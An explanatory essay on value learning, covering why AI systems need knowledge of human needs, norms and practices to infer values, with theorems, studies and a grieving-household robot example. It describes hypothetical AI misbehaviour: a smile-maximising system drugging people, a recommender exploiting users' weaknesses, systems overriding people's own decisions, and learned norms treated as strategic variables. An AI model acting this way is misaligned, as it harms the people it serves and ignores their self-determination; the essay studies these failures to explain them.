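# Social and normative background knowledge that AI systems need for value learning

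## Value learning and the kinds of knowledge it draws on

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, words or judgments, rather than have programmers write those values in by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) is an early statement of the problem, written with very capable future machines in mind. The terminology around it is loose. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 172 papers on the wider goal of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, and found the definitions diverse and often shallow.

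Learning what people value requires some prior knowledge. Someone who sees a customer walk out of a café without paying needs to know about tabs, regulars and theft before concluding anything about what the customer values, and so does a machine. How much must a machine already know about human needs, social norms and everyday practices before it can learn values from people? Can skill in mathematics or code make up for a lack of that knowledge?

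### Why not write the values down

Soares imagines a machine whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. The goal does not forbid stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Soares argues against simply adding the missing prohibitions, because each one rules out some plans without changing what the machine maximises. The argument uses an older proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces and voices, then have a powerful system produce as much of what the first system recognises as possible. The highest-scoring plan would be to mass-produce cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. If the machine had to use real humans, it would score higher by drugging them. If drugs were also forbidden, it would score higher by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains.

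The goal fails because it doesn't specify that the things smiling should be people. Nobody thinks to specify this, because in nearly all human experience the things that smile are people. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes human values as containing countless preferences tied to unstated desires, and cites King Midas, who got what he said rather than what he meant.

Nobody can write a formal definition of a cat that works on video, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats from examples. Soares suggests teaching values the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already speculated that statistical algorithms might do better than asking people to state their values as rules. It also described a circular problem, since learning human values requires powerful AI and ethical AI requires knowledge of human values.

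In *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that written rules are predictable, expose violations and make manipulation harder. They keep a short list of absolute prohibitions but leave most of the rest to judgment, because situations often arise that rules don't cover. Even the part about judgment relies on words like "care" and "wisdom", and a reader who knew nothing about people could do very little with it. Writing values down in ordinary language therefore does not reduce the need for prior knowledge.

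### Behaviour, comparisons and text

Researchers usually represent values formally with a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function and the system tries actions until it finds ones that score well. But for most human purposes, nobody has a reward function to supply. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give driving as an example. Good driving is hard to turn into a formula, so ALVINN, an early self-driving system, learned by copying human drivers.

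Inverse reinforcement learning goes beyond copying a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. This is difficult because behaviour also depends on the person's planner, meaning whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. A man who misses his train may not have cared about catching it, or he may have cared a great deal and misjudged the time. Many values therefore fit any given behaviour, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the underdetermination problem. A mathematical proof shows that observation alone cannot remove this problem, so the learner needs at least one normative assumption, which is an assumption about how behaviour relates to values and cannot itself be learned from behaviour. The paper also describes the problem of predicting how someone would value an outcome they have not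 yet encountered. This would be easy if people valued everything in proportion to pleasure and pain, but human values are messier and depend heavily on context.

Comparisons between answers are the most important source for language models. A language model is an AI system that first learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and is then trained further to adjust how it responds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how this adjustment works. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. A second model is then trained to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal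 scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Finally, the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly.

Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. The data also don't include anyone's reasons. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an annotator compares two answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers it. The annotator may have liked the correct name or the modest tone. A system that infers the right reason does so from prior knowledge about people who ask questions.

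Much of that knowledge presumably comes from human text, such as novels, advice columns and court reports, in which people explain, excuse and condemn one another. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into its training. In 2015, Soares worried that a learner would spend weeks asking its operators about details such as wind patterns and elevation, and would ask whether the happy-looking figures need brains only after the programmers had lost interest. A model trained on so much human text is unlikely to miss the importance of that question, and Soares did allow that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the data it needed.

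Some experimental evidence suggests that the starting point matters. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) had artificial agents choose repeatedly among actions described in text, with rewards that reflected human judgments of those actions on matters such as honesty and fairness. Agents that represented similarities between actions more as humans do explored more safely and generalised better. However, the agents received the human judgments directly as rewards, so the experiment leaves out the hard part of inferring those judgments from what people do.

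### Formal, core and background knowledge

Formal knowledge covers domains such as mathematics, code and board games, where the rules are fully stated and can be used to check answers. Developers teach it to language models through training with verifiable rewards, which is reinforcement learning on tasks, mostly mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), this has become the dominant method for mathematical reasoning. The program extracts the model's final answer, converts it to a standard form and gives a reward if it matches a reference answer. Sun and van der Schaar point out that most tasks offer no rule-based signal like this.

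Core knowledge is the basic grasp of objects, agents, number, space and social partners that some developmental psychologists believe is present from early infancy. On their account, it lets a baby understand that a ball behind a screen still exists and that a person reaching out a hand is trying to get something.

Social and normative background knowledge ("background knowledge" for short) is knowledge of the needs, norms and practices that people use to make sense of one another. A human need is something that a person is harmed by lacking, whether or not they want it, such as food, safety or company. A social norm is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which members maintain by how they respond to breaches. Any response that penalises a breach, from a frown or silence to exclusion, is a sanction. A practice is a shared, organised way of doing something,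 such as queueing or visiting the sick, with its own roles, purposes and standards.

Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, overlaps with social and normative knowledge but doesn't replace it. A system might correctly infer that a visitor intends to hand over a dish but lack the background knowledge to explain why anyone would bring one.

### A house in mourning

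Suppose a household robot works for an elderly couple, and the husband dies. Two days later, the widow has eaten almost nothing. Neighbours have brought eleven casseroles. The husband's coat still hangs in the hall, and the family, who are Jewish, have covered the mirrors. The robot has standing instructions to keep the house in order and to learn what its owner likes.

Core knowledge lets the system tell the widow from the coat, and a visitor reaching for the door from a door swinging in the wind. It needs this to move about the house safely. It uses formal knowledge to deal with the spacing of her heart tablets, the unpaid bills and the clash between the funeral and a hospital appointment. Formal knowledge matters because a mistake with the tablets could kill her.

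A robot with no other knowledge would still do awful things methodically. It would give the coat to charity on Thursday with the rest of the wardrobe, because nobody is expected to wear it. It would turn away the twelfth neighbour with a casserole, because the widow already has eleven, more than one person can eat before they spoil. It would stop making meals when she says she isn't hungry, and it would uncover the mirrors to dust them. Sarma and Hay (2016) describe a grimmer case of the same kind in *Mammalian Value Systems*, in which a domestic robot correctly infers the nutritional value of the family pet and serves it for dinner.

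The robot's conclusions are worse than its actions. It infers that the widow likes casseroles because she accepted eleven of them, and that the coat means little to her because she has not touched it in three days. The second inference is probably backwards, and recording the coat on its hook for longer will not correct it.

A robot that knew about human needs would keep soup within the grieving woman's reach and tell her daughter that her mother isn't eating, since people need food and company in grief even when they refuse both. If it also knew the norms, it would leave the mirrors alone and not ask this week about selling the car. Handling the casseroles takes knowledge of a practice, in which neighbours bring food to the bereaved as a way of visiting them. With that knowledge, the robot would accept the twelfth dish even if the freezer were full, and thank the neighbour.

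Sarma and Hay argue that any system that learns values by observation must begin with rough assumptions about them, and that better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples. They propose drawing those assumptions from the emotional systems that mammals share, including care and grief. In their view, human values combine these mammalian values with human cognition and several thousand years of culture. The shared emotional systems could plausibly help an AI understand the widow's needs, but they would explain little about the mirrors. Sarma and Hay suggest that the cultural part might arise by itself as a system develops, "though not necessarily", and the example of the mirrors supports their caution.

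Askell and Carlsmith discuss someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. The factual answer may well be yes. Askell and Carlsmith advise that Claude should not necessarily claim that nothing could have helped, but can point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the person cared. To follow this advice, a language model has to recognise that the person needs comfort, respond without breaking a norm of honesty, and know how people offer condolences.

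### How the kinds of knowledge differ

| | Are the rules stated? | What settles a right answer? | Variation by place and time | Main ways of acquiring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal knowledge | Yes, in full | The rules, which a program can apply | Almost none | Teaching, exercises, training with verifiable rewards |
| Core knowledge | No | How objects and agents in fact behave | Little | Early infancy, on some psychologists' account |
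| Needs | In part | Whether people come to harm without the thing | Little in the need, much in what meets it | Living with people, caring for them, reading |
| Norms | Some of them | How the group responds to a breach | Great, and sometimes fast | Watching sanctions, receiving them, reading |
| Practices | In outline at best | The judgment of people who are good at the practice | Great, though usually slower | Taking part |

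Formal knowledge and norms differ most in what settles a right answer. Formal checkers can make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes one that tolerates errors in proportion to the size of the number, so it rejects answers that are off by one when the numbers are below ten thousand but accepts all such answers from ten thousand up. Anyone can show that this checker is wrong, because arithmetic fixes the answer independently of the program. A group's norm has no such independent reference. One aunt's frown may mislead the robot about what the family objects to, but if the whole family comes to object to something, that shared objection is the norm.

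In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) add that norms are extremely dense, so that almost every behaviour counts as either acceptable or unacceptable, and that many norms are arbitrary, like dress codes and greeting rituals, yet vigorously enforced. Sanctions also carry little information. If the robot hums while it washes up and the people in the room go quiet, they may be objecting to the tune, the volume, or the fact that it is washing up at all.

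A developer could try putting norms in a database and checking a model's answers against it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts factual questions among the verifiable domains because answers can be checked by database lookup. This seems workable for published customs, and a model could learn from it that Jewish families often cover mirrors in mourning, but no database covers what a particular family minds in a given week.

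### Knowing a norm, learning one and acting on it

People often confuse three questions: whether an AI system knows a norm, whether it acts on that norm, and whether it can learn a new one.

A robot that can explain why mourners cover mirrors knows that norm, probably from text. If the family also has an unspoken rule that nobody sits in the dead man's chair, the robot needs normative competence to learn it, which is the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust its own behaviour. Reading does not guarantee this ability, and a test on familiar norms cannot reveal it, because a model may answer correctly from memory. Wynn and colleagues therefore test models on invented norms that are unlikely to appear in training text, such as saying "brimble" in place of "because".

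A machine could understand exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. Soares compares this with evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. *Follow the Norm* (2026) raises a related worry that when models carry out tasks instead of answering questions, the norms they learned in training may become variables in a strategic calculation. For example, a robot rewarded for tidy cupboards might describe mourning customs flawlessly and still clear out a dead person's wardrobe.

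Some of these questions have more evidence than others. Proofs and philosophical arguments establish what no learner can determine from behaviour or written rules alone, but they cannot measure a particular system. Studies of children help separate what people grasp early from what they learn from others, and surveys record how much needs and norms vary. Most tests of language models measure knowledge of norms. Training experiments can measure whether a system learns a new norm, though usually in a setting much simpler than a family. Incidents with deployed systems give the most direct evidence of whether a system acts on what it knows, but it is hard to tell from the outside whether a robot did not know about the wardrobe or knew and went ahead.

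## Theory: why observed behaviour does not reveal values by itself

If the robot in the mourning house watched the widow for another year, it would learn a great deal about what she does with her husband's coat, but it still could not tell from that alone whether she treasures the coat or has forgotten it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the core of their proof is about two lines long.

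### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann start by giving the learner far more than any real system would have. It knows how the world works, and it knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. It can already predict every action, so further watching would teach it nothing. Its only remaining task is to split the policy into what the person wants and how the person acts on those wants. If π is the policy, R the reward function and p the planner, the learner needs a pair for which

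p(R) = π

Many pairs of planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour, and their reward functions can be very different. For example, one possible planner ignores its reward function and always outputs the person's policy, π. Paired with a reward function that gives a point for every broken plate, this planner correctly predicts everything the person does in every situation. It does so with every other reward function too, so the behaviour rules none of them out.

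Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's order of preference also stays the same. A person who always acts optimally may also behave the same way under two different reward functions in one setting, but observing them in other settings can distinguish the two functions. Observing more settings doesn't resolve the ambiguity discussed here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in all of them.

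The competing explanations can be more plausible than the broken plates. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he almost certainly can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his manner that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, yet calling is a reasonable choice under both explanations.

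Examining the procedure in her brain might settle the question, if anyone could tell which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob. Her friends would settle it by recalling what she does on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that friends already bring a huge number of assumptions about people.

Regret is the usual measure of how badly a system could serve someone after picking the wrong pair. It is the value the person would have got from the best possible course of action minus the value they get from the one the system takes. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about rewards that reach a system in corrupted form. They show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any course of action under any reward function.

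An example with two options shows where the half comes from. A system must either post a letter or burn it, and each option is worth something between −1 and 1 to the owner. The worst possible mistake is to burn the letter when burning is worth −1 and posting is worth 1, for a regret of 2. A system that doesn't know what the owner wants can toss a coin, which gives an average regret of 1, half the maximum, both in this case and in the reverse case, where burning is worth 1 and posting −1. Any other rule does worse in one of the two cases. Since behaviour alone excludes no reward function, watching the owner for any length of time does not help a system that assumes nothing.

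### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they choose among them by preferring simpler ones. This preference seems likely to rule out the broken-plate theory. Armstrong and Mindermann examined the idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

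They found three bizarre explanations that are also very short, and called them degenerate. Applied to the widow, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What a system serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: output her actual behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything at all, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing what she already does |
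| Anti-greedy: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | Get her to do anything except what she does |

Under the greedy explanation, the widow is perfectly rational and skipped dinner because she wanted to, while under the anti-greedy explanation, every choice she makes is a mistake.

A planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour also serve as a program for producing it, because applying the planner to the reward function takes hardly any extra code. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A programmer who has a short program for the behaviour can turn it into any of the three degenerate pairs by adding a few lines. The degenerate pairs must then be close to the simplest possible, and a learner that looks for the simplest explanation may well settle on one of them.

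Even if the learner found the sensible pair of planner and reward function, it couldn't reliably use simplicity to distinguish that pair from one in which the reward function's sign is flipped and the planner flips it back before planning. The second pair produces identical behaviour and its program is barely longer, but under it the person wants the opposite of everything they want under the first.

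This part of the result depends on the choice of programming language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, and every other pair takes millions of characters, the simplest explanation is the right one. Switching between two languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or applying a planner add little length. Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. But a language designed to give the right values a short description would itself contain a normative assumption, because designing it requires knowing a good deal about those values.

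The claim that the sensible pair is noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture, with informal arguments. A full account of someone's irrationality has to include many odd details. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people count as irrational also differs across cultures, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions, so any particular split between wants and mistakes carries information about whoever made it. Thinkers have spent several thousand years looking for a simple recipe for making the split and have not found one.

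These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not quite that it is more complicated than the behaviour, which is complicated too. The shortest program for everything a person would do might well contain something like that person's wants and habits of thought. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain them as well, and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. Simplicity would favour the sensible pair, but only by a few characters, which is a weak basis for inferring someone's values.

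This ambiguity is a more serious problem for value learning than for physics. A physicist could split the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe in equally absurd ways and still predict the next eclipse, so the argument does not undermine physics. A value learner with an absurd split also predicts behaviour perfectly, but it then acts on the wrong values.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. The indifferent explanation remains simple even if the measure includes running time as well as length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple half. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids that use one degenerate explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

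### Assumptions too obvious to state

People work out what others want fairly often and with reasonable agreement, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise.

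Many of these premises seem too trivial to write down. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. The person is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. A system could learn by observation that red faces go with shouting and slammed doors, but not that the anger is unwelcome, and without that premise it might treat a slammed door as a success.

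Other assumptions on the list are less trivial. Some settle conflicts within a person, for instance by ranking moral values above matters of taste. Some concern who the person would like to be, such as someone without unconscious prejudices. Others extend a person's preferences to situations they have never faced. Programmers often add assumptions like these without noticing when they correct an "obvious" error or give data an "obvious" label, much as people who write contracts leave out obvious terms.

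Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out the full list of assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex. They expect developers to proceed by trial and error, adding some assumptions, seeing what the system does and adding more. They think value learning has to be "at least semi-supervised", meaning that somebody must supply some of the answers. Their claim about the length of the list is a believable judgment, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which allows that a single well-chosen assumption could be nearly enough.

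### A guest declines cake

An invented example shows how much one assumption can matter. A host offers a guest cake, and the guest declines. Before this, the host thought there was a 0.7 probability that the guest likes cake and 0.3 that the guest dislikes it. Guests who dislike cake decline it with probability 0.95.

Suppose the host believes that guests who like cake nearly always accept, and decline with probability only 0.05. The probability that this guest dislikes cake is then

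(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 = 0.89

Now suppose the host knows that, in this guest's circle, accepting at the first offer looks greedy, so that people who like cake decline it with probability 0.8. The same refusal gives

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.285 / 0.845 = 0.34

One host will probably never offer this guest cake again, while the other has learned almost nothing. The only difference between them is what they know about manners, since both saw the same thing and started with the same opinion of the guest.

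More observations can make the ignorant host's inference worse. If each refusal counts as separate evidence, a second one raises that host's confidence that the guest dislikes cake from 89% to 99%. The host who knows the custom needs ten refusals to reach about 70%. If everyone in the guest's circle declined with 95% probability, this second host's estimate would stay at 30% even after a thousand refusals. A host who knew that guests customarily refuse once would offer again instead of counting refusals.

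Even a perfect estimate of how much the guest likes cake would not settle whether her politeness is one of her values or an obstacle to them. A system that treats her politeness as part of the planner, along with her biases and mistakes, will try to help her overcome it, perhaps by putting a slice on her plate while she protests. A system that treats it as part of the reward function will respect her refusal. Her behaviour at the table can't show which interpretation is right, because it fits both.

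### When the learner and the person picture different things

An observer can misread what someone wants by wrongly assuming that they understand the situation in the same way. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

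In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees a sequence of actions, ζ, and works out how probable each reward function is:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the probability of those actions given those wants, the learner assumes that the person plans with an accurate idea of how the world works. Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. Their learner infers the person's wants together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the world:

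P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Each candidate explanation now combines a preference R with a belief T̃ about the world, such as "prefers the bakery and thinks the doors are locked". P(R, T̃) is how plausible that combination was before the learner saw any behaviour. P(ζ | R, T̃) is the probability that someone with that preference and belief would have taken every step the learner saw.

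Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do at the real task if it ignores the person's picture of the world. The limit is proportional to the largest reward and to the largest gap between the real world and the pictured one. It rises much faster as later rewards count for more. The multiplier is 90 if each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, and 9,900 if each step takes off 1%. Because an upper limit allows for large errors but does not show that they occur, they also ran a simulation.

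In their story, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know this, she will queue for an overpriced coffee at the fast-food place. The simulation turns the story into three small mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, some of which have lighter notches that a walker can pass through. In the hard case, the simulated walker prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches, so she reaches pink in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two. The ordinary learner inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred pink. When walkers understood the notches, the two learners performed about equally well.

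Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% inferred the preference correctly, and in the hard case 70% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and at 0.76 with the ordinary learner's, although each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not pay attention to notches, and that a walker always picks the preferred goal if it seems accessible. The study therefore shows that people can use this kind of assumption once they have it, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted. The joint learner had the same help, because its designers had built in notches as the thing a walker might miss.

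Outside a maze, nobody gives the system a list of possible explanations for a person's behaviour. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they qualify. A system that doesn't know that eligible people often miss out on benefits in this way can't consider that explanation, and will infer that they don't want the money.

Talking to people doesn't automatically fix the problem. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) discuss a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three. They also note that young children who watch the same amount of liquid being poured into a tall, thin glass and a short,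 wide one believe that the tall glass holds more. If a child fights her brother for the tall glass of juice, a system might infer that she is greedy or likes tall glasses. It would need to know that young children make this mistake to suspect that she only wants her fair share.

### Which things a learner treats as alike

Concepts also determine how widely a lesson generalises. A robot that loses points for stealing sweets should become warier of other kinds of harm, but to do so it must regard them as similar to stealing. Wynn and Sucholutsky tested how much such similarity judgments matter, using agents that learned human judgments of actions described in text. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected ratings of how similar the actions were from people and from a range of language models. Each agent used one model's ratings,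 trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds with feedback, and was then tested on the other 25 without feedback.

For moral judgments, agents scored better on the new actions when their similarity ratings were closer to people's, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation rose to 0.77 when Wynn and Sucholutsky compared only the ratings between practised and new actions. They had expected this from a mathematical analysis, since an agent uses those ratings to apply what it has learned to the new actions.

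The safety benefit during practice was less consistent. For judgments of morality and compassion, agents with more human-like ratings scored higher on average but took slightly more bad actions on the main measure (correlations of 0.14 and 0.13). On new actions, human-like ratings brought no reliable benefit for judgments of difficulty, the main exception among the ten kinds of judgment. Wynn and Sucholutsky suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

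In a control task, the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. Human-like ratings were not the best choice for that task. Seeing the world as people do therefore helps with things people judge, but not with every task. All the judgments came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so "people" here means a fairly specific group.

Most of the nine language models that did the task directly averaged fewer than one bad action. This suggests that they already had much of the relevant knowledge, but also that the task was too easy to measure it.

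### Building in people's failings

If learners go wrong by treating people as rational, developers could build in a model of how people are irrational. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation by dividing a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Someone who discounts rewards this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

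In an example from Evans and colleagues, a walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and would have kept walking if she had firmly wanted the café. A model that assumes people are rational can account for this only as random error. Their program allows for many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and for whether the walker foresees her own temptation. It can infer that she values the café more but gave in to temptation.

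Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. They gave 120 people earlier evidence that the walker preferred the café, and this group rated giving in to temptation, or taking a detour to avoid it, as the best explanation of her route. Another 71 people saw a single walk without that evidence and wrote their own explanations. They favoured mistaken beliefs and plain preferences over temptation, and the program's three leading explanations matched theirs.

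In a last test, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. 54% of them inferred that she preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. A version of the program that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The match between 54% and 59% is limited evidence for the program, because the 54% has a margin of seven points either way and is compatible with an even split. The responses still suggest that many people don't simply count choices.

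Evans and colleagues state that learning preferences requires built-in assumptions about how preferences relate to what the system observes. Their assumptions include a short list of human failings and, less explicitly, the judgement that the pull of a nearby doughnut is a failing. The walker's route fits equally well with the assumption that she truly prefers doughnuts whenever they are close. Most people would agree with Evans and colleagues about someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit, but it's less clear that eating a doughnut on a Saturday is a failing.

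### Learning people's failings from data

A system that assumes a fixed set of human biases can infer the wrong values if the set omits the bias that caused the behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that accounted only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

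They instead tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from examples. Because they knew the theorem, they stated their assumptions explicitly. One was that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, since a person who consistently minimises the negative of a reward function would behave just like one who maximises the reward function itself. They therefore also assumed either that the system knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To build in near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the examples.

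The test used 8,000 demonstrations from each of twelve simulated people with various biases, who moved around 14-by-14 grids. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward a system would earn if it planned perfectly with the reward function it had inferred.

| Assumption about the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 80% |
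| Planner learned from data, with wants known in some tasks | 90% |
| Planner learned from data, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Planner learned from data, with no such starting point | 3% |

The drop to 3% is an experimental example of what the theorem describes. The learner without a starting point predicted people's actions better, even though its estimate of what they wanted was almost useless. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the learner that started near optimal.

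Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because a learned planner is only approximate. For the rational demonstrator, an exact model of the planner earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. That gap reflects the neural networks of 2019, and better networks could shrink it, but they would still need a starting assumption. The demonstrators were also all simulated, and real people have failings that the simulations did not include.

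A system that learns people's failings can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that earns a point whenever a user watches a video to the end. In their model, whether a user finishes a video depends equally on how well it suits the user's tastes and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit the user's weaknesses. A recommender with information about both tastes and weaknesses got users to finish about 77% of videos, and left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish about 46% and left them better off. We can't tell from the simulation how common such exploitation is, because Gorman and Armstrong chose how the simulated users respond to tricks.

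Armstrong and Mindermann noticed a related danger. A system that has learned what someone wants, and detects that they are pursuing it badly, can often score higher by making the decision for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's mathematics has no term for self-determination, so someone would have to add that too.

### People who are still finding out what they like

So far, the person's way of planning has stayed fixed while the system watches. But someone new to films may try five genres before discovering a love of thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that what a system can infer from such a person depends heavily on what it assumes about how the person learns.

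The system might assume only that the person gets better, so that the average gap between their choices and the best choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, it can then guess that whatever the person did last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total error will exceed the person's own by at most 1. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. A diner who orders the same dish every night may love it and dislike the rest of the menu, or she may find every dish equally good, and watching her order it again won't show which is true.

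The system can learn much more under the stronger assumption that the person chooses better options more often, according to a fixed exponential rule, and that their impressions of the options become accurate over time. It can then estimate each option's value from how often the person chooses it, and under suitable conditions the average error shrinks towards zero. The difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β, a number that measures how consistently the person picks the better option and that the method takes as given. Someone who orders tea three times as often as coffee values tea 1.10 more if β is 1, and 0.55 more if β is 2.

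The cake example shows that this guarantee does not extend to a person's underlying tastes. With β at 1, a guest who likes cake but politely declines it four times out of five would get a value for declining that is 1.39 above accepting. This fairly describes what she prefers to do as a guest, but a system that treats it as her taste in cake makes the same mistake as the ignorant host. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the exponential rule doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and they leave more realistic models of people to future work.

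### Which assumptions, and where they could come from

The assumptions that let a learner infer values from behaviour can have little to do with society. The near-optimal starting point that took a learned planner from 3% to 86% amounts to assuming that people are roughly good at getting what they want. This assumption includes no social knowledge, yet it was enough in a grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. So the theorem establishes that a learner needs something besides behaviour, but not that it needs background knowledge of needs, norms and practices. The case for background knowledge has to come from situations like the refused cake, where someone who is perfectly good at getting what she wants still turns the cake down.

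The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a system could learn the missing assumptions from text. Writing is itself behaviour, and a sentence such as "no, really, I couldn't" needs interpreting like any other act, so a learner that assumed nothing would get no further by reading than by watching people. But Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree in their judgments of one another's irrationality, and human writing is full of such judgments. A system that had absorbed them might need little more from its makers than the assumption that these judgments are worth trusting. A theorem about planners can't settle whether today's language models have absorbed them.

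## Philosophical and legal arguments: the unwritten part of everyday practices

Gorman and Armstrong expected the list of assumptions behind value learning to be too long to write out by hand. Several philosophers hold that no list would be enough, however long, because much of what people know about living together does not consist of statements. If they are right, developers can't supply the missing knowledge just by writing a more thorough list.

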